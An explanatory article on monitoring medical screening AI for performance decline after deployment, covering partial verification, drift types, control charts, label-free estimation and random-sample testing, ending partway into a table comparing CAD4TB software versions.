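# How National Screening Programmes Detect Declining AI Performance After Deployment

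## Screening AI and why its errors can go unseen

Screening means looking for a disease in people who have not gone to a doctor about it, to find it while treatment still works well. Public health programmes in many countries now use artificial intelligence to read screening images: chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB), retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, pictures of the cervix for changes that can turn into cancer, and mammograms (breast X-rays). This software, usually called computer-aided detection (CAD), scores each image for how likely disease is. Anyone whose score reaches a set threshold goes on to further testing.

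A CAD product can lose accuracy after a programme adopts it if the software, the equipment or the people being screened change. If the AI starts raising too many false alarms, follow-up clinics fill up and staff complain. But people whose disease it misses go home with a normal result, and most programmes don't test them again.

### From image to diagnosis

Residents of Delhi's slum districts aged 15 or over can walk into a temporary camp in a school or community hall and have a chest X-ray, whether or not they have a cough. Software from the Indian company Qure.ai reads the image. Staff ask for a sputum sample only if the software flags the X-ray as suggestive of TB, and a laboratory then runs a molecular test on the sample to confirm or rule out the disease. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that 168,568 people had X-rays at these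 camps between July 2025 and March 2026.

Programmes set very different thresholds. *Overview of Country Programs using Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Chest Radiographs*, which covers nine countries, lists thresholds on a product called CAD4TB of 70 for Pakistan's mobile X-ray vans and 25 for a community study in rural South Africa. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the same score can mean different things in different versions of a product. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but sends more people for sputum tests.

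Eye screening in the UK still relies mostly on people. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the process. Everyone aged 12 or over with diabetes is invited every one or two years to have the backs of their eyes photographed. A trained first grader looks for damage. Photographs that show damage or are hard to read go to a second grader, and a third settles any disagreement. People with no damage or only mild changes return at their next routine appointment, while those with more significant changes may need more tests and treatment. AI would take over the first grader's job. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes the version that researchers have evaluated in England, in which human graders review every case the AI flags and a random 10% of the cases it clears.

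Cervical screening uses AI at a later step. *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study* (de Sanjosé, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a nine-country project in which a woman takes her own vaginal sample and a laboratory tests it for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer. About 80% of women test negative, and screening ends there for nearly all of them. The others have a pelvic examination, in which a health worker applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix, photographs it, and takes biopsies from up to four of the patches that the acid has turned white. AI software uses the photograph to score the risk of precancer. Each country bases the decision to treat on the biopsy, on what the clinician sees, or on the HPV result. Treatment destroys the abnormal tissue with heat or cuts it out. In the study's first phase, the AI score does not affect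 care, an arrangement known as silent running. The second phase would use the score in decisions about patients' care.

Mammograms usually get two human readers. In Norway, two radiologists interpret every woman's images without knowing each other's conclusion (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *AIMS Norway*). *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) describes how Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, has replaced one of the two readers with AI for most women. When the software gives a low score, the AI counts as the first reader and one radiologist as the second. When the score is intermediate or high, two radiologists read the images with help from the AI's output. Disagreements go to a consensus list, and a radiologist always makes the final decision to recall a woman for examination, ultrasound and perhaps a needle biopsy. The AI was the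 first reader in 67% of the 79,270 screenings between November 2021 and the end of 2022.

### Where the systems run

Tuberculosis programmes use CAD on the largest scale. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended it since 2021 and announced its approval of six products in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice from the European AIDS Treatment Group (EATG). Pakistan's vans alone carried out more than 1.5 million X-ray screens between 2017 and 2021. A project described in Stop TB Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software* screened over 430,000 people in seven countries from late 2021 to 2023, using X-ray machines small enough to carry. Use will probably grow, as EATG's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026) reports agreements that cut the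 price of two suppliers' software by up to 65% for public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries.

Diabetic eye screening has fewer national deployments. Singapore uses SELENA+ across its national programme, and the system scans the eyes of over 100,000 patients a year, according to Synapxe, the country's health technology agency. Scotland has used an older, rule-based program since 2011, and a deployment in India has screened some 600,000 patients. Modern Retina's *Norway first in world to deploy autonomous AI eye screening technology* reports that the regional health authority for south-eastern Norway has approved a product that works without a human grader, but the article is based on a company news release. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading, and it took comments on new evidence until August.

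Much of the work on AI in breast screening outside Denmark consists of trials. England launched one on 23 November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial is called EDITH, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*. AI for cervical screening is at an earlier stage, and the PAVE study, with up to 100,000 women, tests whether the method works at all.

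### Measuring accuracy

To judge whether an AI was right about someone, a programme needs a reference standard, which is a test or expert judgement that it treats as the truth. This is usually a sputum test for TB, a biopsy for cancer, and the agreed verdict of expert graders for eye disease. None of these is perfect. In Pakistan, for instance, doctors then examined some people whose X-rays looked like TB but whose sputum tests were negative.

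The invented figures below show 10,000 screened people, all of whom have had the reference test.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| AI clears | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the AI flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 8,910 of 9,900, also 90%. The flag rate is the share of all people screened whom it flags, here 1,080 of 10,000, or 10.8%.

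Predictive values measure how often a positive or negative result is correct. Of the 1,080 people flagged, only 90 are ill, so the positive predictive value is 8.3%. Of the 8,920 cleared, 8,910 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 99.9%. The negative predictive value is this high mostly because the disease is rare. An AI that cleared all 10,000 people without examining any images would have a negative predictive value of 99%.

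### Nobody tests the people who go home

Real programmes can rarely fill in the whole table. They know the flagged row, because flagged people get the reference test, but they have only a total for the cleared row. This is called partial verification. It happens mostly because of cost, since programmes use CAD to avoid giving everybody a sputum test.

In Delhi, for example, the software flagged 18,377 people, 10.9% of those screened. Of these, 16,866 completed the molecular test and 877 had TB. The Pioneer gives no test results for the other 150,191 people screened. If the software catches 90% of TB cases, it missed roughly 97 people. If it catches 60%, it missed nearly 600. Both estimates ignore the flagged people who never completed the test. The published figures are consistent with either rate. Anyone who calculated sensitivity from the known cases alone would get 100%, because the software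 flagged all of them.

The same gap can hide a decline in the AI's performance. If the sensitivity in the table above halves to 45%, the AI flags 1,035 people, of whom 45 have the disease, and misses 55 others who have it. If the AI instead works as well as before but the disease becomes half as common, it flags 1,040 people, of whom 45 have the disease, and misses 5. A manager who sees only the flags and confirmed cases would have almost no way to tell whether the AI had got worse or the disease had become less common.

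Programmes still use these figures to guide decisions. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a TB project in Manila that started with a threshold of 25, chosen to match the 35% of people whom radiologists on site had been referring. The project raised the threshold to 28 when referrals ran high, and later to 32. After the last increase, referrals fell below 25%, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9% of people screened to 4.2%. Some of that drop may be people with TB who scored between 28 and 32, and some may be because fewer ill people came. Only people above the threshold went for sputum tests, so the counts can't be used to separate the two explanations.

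Some programmes do test some of the people their AI clears. Nigeria's takes sputum from people with symptoms whatever their CAD score, as did the South African study. This catches some of the AI's misses, but not a representative share, because more than 40% of people with confirmed disease in India's national TB survey reported none of the usual symptoms. Vietnam had a radiologist read the X-rays alongside the software and tested anyone whose X-ray either flagged as abnormal, which leaves out only the cases that both miss. PAVE goes further in its first phase, when every HPV-positive woman should get a tissue diagnosis regardless of her AI score.

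The random 10% check in the English eye-screening model is the most informative of these checks for a live programme, because a random sample of cleared people can be used to estimate how many cases were missed among all of them. It also takes a lot of expert work to find each missed case. In the table, 10 of the 8,920 cleared people are ill, so experts who re-examined a random tenth of them would look at 892 people and find one missed case on average.

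### Interval cancers: a signal that comes late

Breast screening programmes can also learn about their misses from interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment is due. England can count them because cancer registries collect diagnoses from across each region, and the screening service links those records to its own. According to the government's guidance note *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, last updated in 2020, 8 of every 1,000 women screened receive a cancer diagnosis, and about 3 of the remaining 992 develop an interval cancer within three years. That comes to around 6,000 women with interval cancers a year in England.

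About 80% of interval cancers are not mistakes, because the earlier mammogram shows no sign of cancer even when reviewers go back to it. Another 13% had signs that most readers would have missed, and 7% had signs that most would have caught. The raw count therefore changes little when screening misses more cancers. If the number of missed cancers doubled, the interval cancer rate would rise only from about 3 per 1,000 to 3.6.

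Interval cancer rates are also slow to measure. Sweden's MASAI trial of AI-supported screening, which enrolled 106,000 women, had to complete two years of follow-up before it could evaluate interval cancers, as Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports. Denmark treats the interval cancer rate as a national quality indicator, and its Capital Region has used AI since November 2021, but in February 2026 Vejborg still listed interval cancer data as the next step.

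Most TB programmes have nothing comparable. A man the software clears at a screening camp may fall ill eight months later and go to a clinic across the city, where nobody connects his diagnosis with the earlier X-ray. Even if the records were perfectly linked, it could be unclear whether the software missed the disease or he developed it after the screening. People with diabetes, by contrast, return for new eye photographs every year or two, which gives the programme another chance to find disease it missed, though the same software may well miss it again.

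### What can change after deployment

Drift is any change after deployment in the images, the people screened, the disease or the software that may alter the AI's accuracy. Silent decay is a fall in accuracy that does not show up in the programme's routine figures.

The most abrupt change comes from a new software version. After the supplier updates the product, the same X-ray gets a different score, so an unchanged threshold picks out different people. All three products on which WHO based its 2021 recommendation had newer versions by June 2025.

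A change of equipment alters the images the software analyses, even though the software itself stays the same. A programme might buy portable X-ray machines or a different retinal camera, or the manufacturer might adjust how a machine processes contrast. A radiologist may find the new images good, but the software was trained on images with a particular texture and brightness, and its scores can shift when these change.

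An AI's performance also depends on who is screened. Pakistan's vans went to hospitals, factories, mines and prisons, and how common and how advanced the disease is differs between such places. A change in prevalence alone affects the predictive values but not sensitivity or specificity. A change in the mix of people can affect those too, because early disease leaves fainter marks than late disease. The UK National Screening Committee notes that some eye-screening systems may perform differently by ethnicity or age. If so, a shift in who attends would change overall accuracy even if the software stayed the same.

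The hardest change to spot is one in the relation between image and disease. The images look the same as before, but a given shadow on the lung now means TB less often, perhaps because another infection that leaves similar shadows is spreading. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several developers reworked their products to look for both TB and COVID-19. Vaccination could have a comparable effect on cervical screening. Vaccines against HPV types 16 and 18 target the cause of about 70% of cervical cancers, so a different mix of infections will cause the white patches seen in photographs of vaccinated generations. Software trained on unvaccinated women would still apply the old probabilities that such patches indicate disease.

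In practice these changes arrive together. A programme that buys portable machines to reach remote villages changes its equipment and the population it screens at the same time, and may well get a new software version too. Identifying the cause matters because the remedies differ. Recalibration, which means choosing a new threshold without retraining the model, can correct for scores that have all moved up or down, but it does little for software that has become worse at telling ill people from healthy ones.

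### Decay, or a figure that was always too high

Suppose a programme tests a random sample of the people its AI has cleared and works out that the system catches 75% of cases, while the supplier's study found 90%. This gap alone doesn't show that the AI has got worse, because it may have caught only 75% since it was switched on.

Studies done before deployment can overstate accuracy. The ill participants often come from hospitals and have advanced disease that is easy to see. The test images may come from the same clinics as the training images. Researchers sometimes choose the threshold that does best on the same data they report, or leave out images too poor to assess, which a live programme has to deal with. Partial verification also inflates sensitivity, as the Delhi arithmetic shows.

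A single measurement cannot show whether the AI has decayed or the original performance figure was too high. Showing decay requires at least two measurements, made in the same programme with the same method, including one at or near the start. If the AI has decayed, the programme can look for what changed and perhaps reverse it by returning to the earlier software version or recalibrating. If the original figure was too high, there is no better state to return to, and the programme has to consider whether it should have bought the system.

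Denmark's Capital Region prepared better than most. Before going live, researchers ran the AI on 114,421 past screening examinations from the region's own programme, none of which had been used to train the software. They had two years of follow-up, so the known cancers included 327 interval cancers. This gave the region a proper local baseline for version 1.7.0 of the software, but by February 2026 the region was running version 2.1.0-B.

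## What statistics can and cannot detect without knowing who is ill

A baseline only helps if the programme can measure accuracy again later, and the one figure it gets for free is the flag rate. Staff can read it off the system every evening without testing anybody. It depends on how common the disease is and on both kinds of accuracy:

flag rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Here p is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The first term covers the ill people the AI flags, and the second covers the healthy people it flags by mistake. When a disease is rare, the second term makes up nearly the whole sum.

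If prevalence is 1%, sensitivity 90% and specificity 70%, the AI correctly flags 0.9% of people screened and wrongly flags 29.7%, for a total flag rate of 30.6%. If sensitivity then falls to 70%, correct flags drop to 0.7% of people screened and the flag rate drops to 30.4%. The programme now finds 70 cases per 10,000 people screened instead of 90, but the flag rate, its most visible statistic, has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points.

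A fall of 0.2 percentage points in the flag rate would go unnoticed at a site that screens 1,000 people a week, because chance alone typically moves the weekly rate by about 1.5 points. Detecting the fall with reasonable confidence would take some 330,000 people, and specificity would have to stay constant while they were screened. If specificity improved from 70% to 70.2%, the flag rate would fall by the same amount. There are 99 healthy people for every ill one, so a one-point change in specificity moves the flag rate 99 times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity.

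The programme also knows what share of the people screened are flagged and turn out to be ill, which is p × Se. These two equations have three unknowns, so a decline in the AI's performance can look like a fall in the disease's prevalence. The table compares the two situations per 10,000 people screened, with specificity held at 70%.

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Flagged | Cases found | Cases missed |
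|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00% | 90% | 3,060 | 90 | 10 |
| The AI gets worse | 1.00% | 70% | 3,040 | 70 | 30 |
| The disease gets rarer | 0.78% | 90% | 3,047 | 70 | 8 |

The last two rows differ by only 7 flags in 10,000 people, so telling them apart by flag rate would take almost 3 million people. More sophisticated analysis of the same two totals doesn't help, because many combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity fit them exactly. For example, a perfectly sensitive AI at a prevalence of 0.7% would produce a flag rate of 30.4% and find 70 cases per 10,000 people, and so would an AI that misses half of all cases at a prevalence of 1.4%. Specificity would be within 0.2 points of 70% in both cases. A separate survey of prevalence could resolve the ambiguity, but it would have to be precise enough to distinguish 1% from 0.78% among the people who attend screening.

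### Changes that leave no trace in the images

Individual scores and images contain more information than two totals, and most research on monitoring tries to use it. How much that information can reveal depends on what has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of the field, sorts the possible changes by which probability they affect. Here, X stands for the image and Y for whether the person is ill.

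- **Covariate shift:** the mix of images P(X) changes, but a given image still means disease as often as before. An AI trained on elderly people and then used on younger ones may face this.
- **Label shift:** the prevalence P(Y) changes, while the images of ill people and of healthy people each look as they did.
- **Concept shift:** the mix of images stays the same, but P(Y|X), the chance of disease given the image, changes, as with the lung shadow that comes to mean TB less often.

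A monitoring method that works without labels (reference test results) uses only the images and the AI's scores, with no information about who is ill. Pure concept shift changes neither the images nor the scores, so no label-free method can detect it, however much data the programme collects. Detecting it requires giving people the reference test.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure such as the weekly flag rate against limits that it should rarely cross. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the chart's purpose as distinguishing ordinary variation from variation with a special cause, which the hospital then has to find. The limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average. With 1,000 people a week and an average flag rate of 30.6%, the limits are 26.2% and 35.0%, and the rate would cross them by chance about once in 370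 weeks. A jump to 40%, which new equipment might cause, would cross the upper limit in the first week.

Smaller changes that persist call for a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up the deviations week after week:

S this week = max(0, S last week + this week's flag rate − usual flag rate − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. A second sum detects falls in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control (2024)*, which applies the method to medical images, gives half a standard deviation as a common choice for k. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) sets h at four standard deviations. In the example, k would be 0.73 points and h 5.8 points. If the flag rate rises to 33.6% and stays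 there, the weekly rate crosses the ordinary upper limit in fewer than one week in five, but the CUSUM gains about 2.3 points a week and typically passes 5.8 in the third week.

A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% lowers the weekly flag rate by only 0.2 points. This is less than the allowance of 0.73 points that the chart subtracts each week, so the sum keeps dropping back to zero. A smaller allowance would cause more false alarms, and the programme would still need hundreds of thousands of people to detect the fall.

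Control charts assume that the population screened stays about the same. When a mobile X-ray van moves from a factory to a prison, the chart may well raise an alarm even though the AI works as well as before. Adjusting for who attends helps a little. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, using past chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts, which they ran through two commercial AI products. For each finding, such as fluid around the lung, they estimated how often the AI should report it given the patients' age and sex. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart accumulated evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. They simulated 5,000 histories without drift and chose limits that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them.

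The outputs stayed stable for most findings. These results cover only one trust, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team extracted the other trust's data too late. Some authors work for the company behind the platform. The charts are designed to detect much larger changes than the one in the example. There, halving the odds of a flag would cut the flag rate from 30.6% to 18%, while losing 20 points of sensitivity lowers those odds by about 1%.

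### Comparing scores and comparing images

An AI's scores could shift without changing how many people reach the threshold, so it helps to compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for two batches of scores, such as those from last March and this March. It compares the share of people at or below each possible score in the two batches and takes the largest difference. With 1,000 people per batch, a difference of more than 6 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level.

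The test has the same limitation as the flag rate, because ill people are only 1% of each batch. Even if the AI stopped detecting the disease entirely, and every ill person's score fell from the top of the scale to the bottom, the true gap could not exceed 1 percentage point. A gap that small becomes statistically significant only with about 37,000 people in each batch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends the related Anderson–Darling test for shifts in rare events, but no test can make up for how little ill people affect the distribution. All these tests also assume that each batch is a set of independent draws, which is false if, for instance, the same patients appear several times.

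Other tests look at the images themselves. A neural network first reduces each image to a list of numbers, known as features, that describe its appearance. The most widely used comparison is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a function that gives a high value to two images with similar features and a low value to two that differ:

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

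If both batches come from the same source, the averages are similar and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is too large to be due to chance, a computer shuffles the images between the batches many times and recalculates the result each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one. The test assumes that the features capture whatever affects the AI, and it does not measure whether a change does any harm.

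Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken between 2016 and 2020. They measured the AI's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, but an MMD test on image features combined with the AI's outputs detected a change, with some delay, both when the first wave began and when it ended.

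Kore and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor images as well as accuracy. A programme manager could just as well conclude that it was a false alarm. It isn't certain that the AI was working normally, because the AUROC was an average over 14 findings, and in the simulated drifts the figures for single findings moved more than the averages did. The "true" answers also came from software that read the radiologists' reports.

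The test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers replaced part of a batch with men, a test with 500 images never came close to significance, and one with 4,000 images reached it only after they had replaced 40% of the batch. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups for no obvious reason. Replacing 5% of a batch with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the test, but it took 30% for patients over 65.

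*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three kinds of detector on 130,486 retinal photographs. The best was a neural network trained to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two batches must differ. With 1,000 images from each period, half for training and half for testing, it detected a shift in image quality every time. Even with 30,000 training images, it detected a shift in the patients' sex, which people can't see in a retinal photograph, only 79% of the time.

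Koch and colleagues also show how much a change in who attends screening could affect an AI's performance. Their eye-disease AI caught between 50% and 79% of cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity.

### An alarm is not evidence of harm

Two experiments from 2026 distinguish changes in the images from declines in the AI's performance. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as by changing their brightness, blurring them or rotating them, and ran them through two public AI models. An MMD test on image features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and an MMD test on the models' outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, each test gave false alarms in only one or two of 30 trials.

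The last step of such a model is a linear formula that turns about a thousand features into a handful of outputs, so it is possible to calculate changes to the features that leave every output unchanged. As a control, the team made six such changes. The feature test raised an alarm for all six and the output test for none. A feature alarm can therefore correctly detect a change that has no effect on any patient.

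Output tests also have limits. The average shift in the predicted probabilities best predicted how much worse those probabilities became, but it did worse than a naive guess at predicting the loss in AUROC. Both models were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the team's preset threshold of 0.75, but a repeat with two better models gave the same split between feature and output alarms.

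Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied tumour detection in tissue images from hospitals with different scanners. The MMD was about 25 times its normal level at two new sites, but AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first and rose slightly at the second. The AI's confidence, measured by how far its probabilities were from 50%, distinguished the two sites by falling at the first and rising at the second.

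That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from two sites, and half the images showed a tumour. In a screening programme, 99% of people are healthy, so they largely determine the AI's average confidence. The AI could become confidently wrong about most people who are ill, and the average would barely change.

### Estimating accuracy from the AI's own confidence

A more ambitious method calculates sensitivity from the AI's scores alone. This requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that of the people given a 3% chance of disease, 3% have it. Calibration in this sense does not depend on where the threshold is set.

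*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. In the running example, the average probability among the 3,060 flagged people would be 2.9%, so about 90 of them should be ill. Among the 6,940 cleared people it would be 0.14%, so about 10 should be ill. Dividing 90 by the expected total of 100 ill people gives an estimated sensitivity of 90% without any sputum tests.

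The estimate is accurate only if about 0.14% of the people cleared are in fact ill. Suppose new equipment hides signs of early TB, and the AI now clears 30 ill people instead of 10. The true share rises to 0.43%, but the AI cleared these people because it gave them very low probabilities of TB, so the estimate stays at about 90%. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) explains that a model's confidence reflects how ambiguous an image is, and is a poor guide to errors on kinds of image absent from its training data.

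One correction, called average threshold confidence, uses labelled data from before deployment to find the confidence level at which the share of images above it equals the known accuracy. The share of new images above that level is then the estimate of current accuracy. Another, called difference of confidences, subtracts any fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues extended both methods to sensitivity and specificity and tested them on three large collections of chest X-rays. For overall accuracy, the average error was under 1 percentage point on data like the training data and about 5 points on data from elsewhere.

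The methods did worse when the researchers created particular shifts. They trained a model to rely on white bars added to the images and then made the bars misleading. The estimates fell with real performance, but not as far. When the researchers varied the prevalence between 5% and 95%, every method performed poorly. The original prevalence was 38%, and even the lowest level they tested was several times what most screening programmes see.

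Rare diseases make this harder still, because overall accuracy then depends almost entirely on healthy people. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the probabilities separately for each class so that the common class doesn't dominate the rare ones. On everyday photographs and skin lesions, their best version's estimates were off by an average of 3 points for accuracy and 16 for sensitivity. An error of 16 points could hide most of a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%. Ranking several models by a label-free score seems easier. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ordered six chest X-ray models almost correctly in its best case, but still describes estimating performance without labels as an open problem.

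### Testing a small random sample

The alternative is to find out who is ill, but only for a sample. Sensitivity concerns ill people alone, so what counts is how many of them the sample contains. To detect a fall from Se₀ to Se₁, the number needed is

n = [z₁ × √(Se₀(1 − Se₀)) + z₂ × √(Se₁(1 − Se₁))]² ÷ (Se₀ − Se₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.645 if the programme accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.842 if it wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 85%, the formula gives 43.4, which rounds up to 44 ill people. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample needs about 4,400 people to include that many.

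This estimate is somewhat optimistic. The formula uses an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 52 ill people. The formula also treats the original 95% as known. If the programme has to estimate that figure too, it needs about 110 ill people, and therefore about 11,000 tests, at each of the two times. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 150 ill people even with a known baseline.

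The reference standard must also be extremely accurate. If it wrongly labels 0.5% of healthy people as ill, a sample of 4,400 will contain about 22 false cases alongside the 44 real ones. The AI correctly clears most of the false cases, so an AI with a true sensitivity of 95% would seem to catch only 73%. The same error rate at the baseline would at least make the two figures comparable, which is another reason to use the same method both times. Refusals are also a problem, because the sample is no longer random if people with early disease are less likely to come back for the test.

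Someone also has to decide in advance how large a fall in performance matters. Dolin and colleagues test whether performance has dropped by more than an agreed margin, taking chance variation into account. A fixed rule that ignores chance can raise false alarms. In *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025), an automated system retrained any medical imaging model if one of its performance figures fell by more than 5%. It retrained 8 of 18 models. For six of those, the "before" and "after" images were random portions of the same collection, so there was no drift to correct.

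### Getting more from each test

If a programme already tests everyone the AI flags, about 1,350 of the 4,400 people would be tested anyway at a specificity of 70%, which leaves about 3,050 extra tests on people the AI has cleared. Most of those tests are very unlikely to find illness, because most cleared people have very low scores. Ill people whom the AI misses tend to score just below the threshold, so it is more efficient to test a larger share of people in that range.

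Suppose the AI clears 6,940 people, of whom 10 are ill, and 8 of those 10 are among the 900 cleared people who scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 700 cleared people would include one missed case on average. If the programme instead tests 300 of the 900 and 400 of the other 6,040, it can expect to find almost three.

The programme must weight each case it finds to account for the untested people in the same group, because it deliberately tested a larger share of people where cases are common. It tested one in three people near the threshold, so each case there counts as 3. It tested about one in 15 of the others, so each case among them counts as 15. These weights make the estimate right on average, and it is as precise as one from about 1,280 randomly chosen people. The same proportional reduction would cut the 3,050 extra tests to about 1,700.

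The method assumes that every cleared person has a known, non-zero chance of selection. It works badly if the AI starts giving very low scores to people who are ill, for instance because it can't detect some kind of damage in images from a new X-ray machine. Each such case in the sample counts as 15, so the estimate changes greatly depending on whether the sample happens to include one. A programme that tested only people near the threshold to save money would never find these cases, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

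Labelled results can also go into a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, one ill person at a time. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the version that hospitals use to monitor surgeons. If an AI should miss 5% of cases and the alarm is meant for a miss rate of 15%, each miss adds log(0.15 ÷ 0.05), or 1.10, to the total and each case caught subtracts 0.11, so ten cases caught in a row roughly cancel one miss. A string of misses can raise an alarm before the full sample is complete. Kundu and colleagues used a CUSUM to track the sensitivity of mammography AI across successive batches of images. They changed the mix of patients halfway through and report that the chart quickly picked up declines linked to groups on which the AI performed poorly.

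Labels are only useful if they arrive in time. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation (2026)* simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision (its positive predictive value) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. With immediate labels, a simple check on precision raised an alarm soon after the decline began. A week's delay in the labels delayed the alarm by several simulation steps. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the simulation ended before the check raised an alarm. Interval cancers are also slow to provide labels, but a sputum test on a random sample of the people cleared this week avoids that delay.

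### Hundreds of sites, every week

False alarms add up across sites and tests. A national programme that tests 300 sites every week at the 5% level will get about 15 false alarms a week when nothing is wrong. Charts with three-standard-deviation limits reduce this to about 42 a year across all the sites. The CUSUM settings above, which give each site a false alarm roughly once in 168 weeks, would produce over 90 a year. Every extra figure the programme monitors adds more. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested 22 features at each step and got sporadic alarms from the start, before any drift.

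Most alarms are then false because few sites have a real problem, just as most people who screen positive for a rare disease are healthy. If 3 of the 300 sites have a real problem and the weekly test catches 80% of them, the programme can expect about 17 alarms a week, of which two or three are true. Staff who have to investigate more than a dozen false alarms every week are likely to stop following them up.

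The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 300 sites, each test then has a false-alarm risk of one in 6,000, and a false alarm occurs somewhere in the network in about one week in 20. The correction also reduces power. By the formula above, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% at a single site would take about 118 ill people instead of 44.

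A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. In the standard procedure, the programme ranks the 300 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 10% ÷ 300, the second with twice that limit, the third with three times that limit, and so on. It finds the last p-value on the list that is below its limit, and acts on that site and every site earlier in the list. On average, no more than a tenth of the alarms should be false, provided the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. This procedure works for one week's batch of tests, but monitoring continues indefinitely, so Dolin and colleagues recommend newer procedures that control the rate as tests continue to arrive.

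Programmes can also pool their sites. No single clinic can test 4,400 people to check its AI, but 300 sites would need to test only about 15 people each. A pooled sample works well when a new software version reaches every site at once, because the damage would be everywhere. It is useless for finding one bad site. If the AI at one site in 300 missed every case, national sensitivity would fall only from 95% to 94.7%. Local charts of the flag rate are still useful for this, since a faulty machine may well change how many healthy people the AI flags, and the charts can detect that kind of change.

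## The same images read by successive software versions

Unlike most other causes of drift, a software update is something a programme can test before it affects anyone's care. Staff can run the old and new versions on stored images from past screening and compare the scores. The people, their disease, the X-ray machines and the reference tests are the same in both runs, so any difference must come from the software.

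This paired design also needs fewer ill people. With separate samples, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% takes about 110 ill people in each sample. If both versions read the same images, about 85 ill people are enough for the whole comparison, assuming that for every 100 ill people the new version misses 12 whom the old one caught and catches 2 whom the old one missed. The programme can also reuse these people's images and test results for every later update.

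Re-reading old images can't show how either version performs on images from X-ray machines that the programme has bought since, or on the people who attend now. It also can't show how staff respond to the software. For example, radiologists may start to dismiss alarms if a new version raises more of them.

### A threshold of 40 in three versions of CAD4TB

In rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, 9,912 residents had chest X-rays at a mobile camp. Staff asked for sputum from anyone who had symptoms or scored above 25 on version 5 of CAD4TB, and laboratory tests confirmed TB in 99 people. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, then ran versions 6 and 7 on the same X-rays. In the results below, the median scores and the shares sent for sputum tests cover all 9,912 people, and the other figures cover the 4,976 who gave sputum.

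| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
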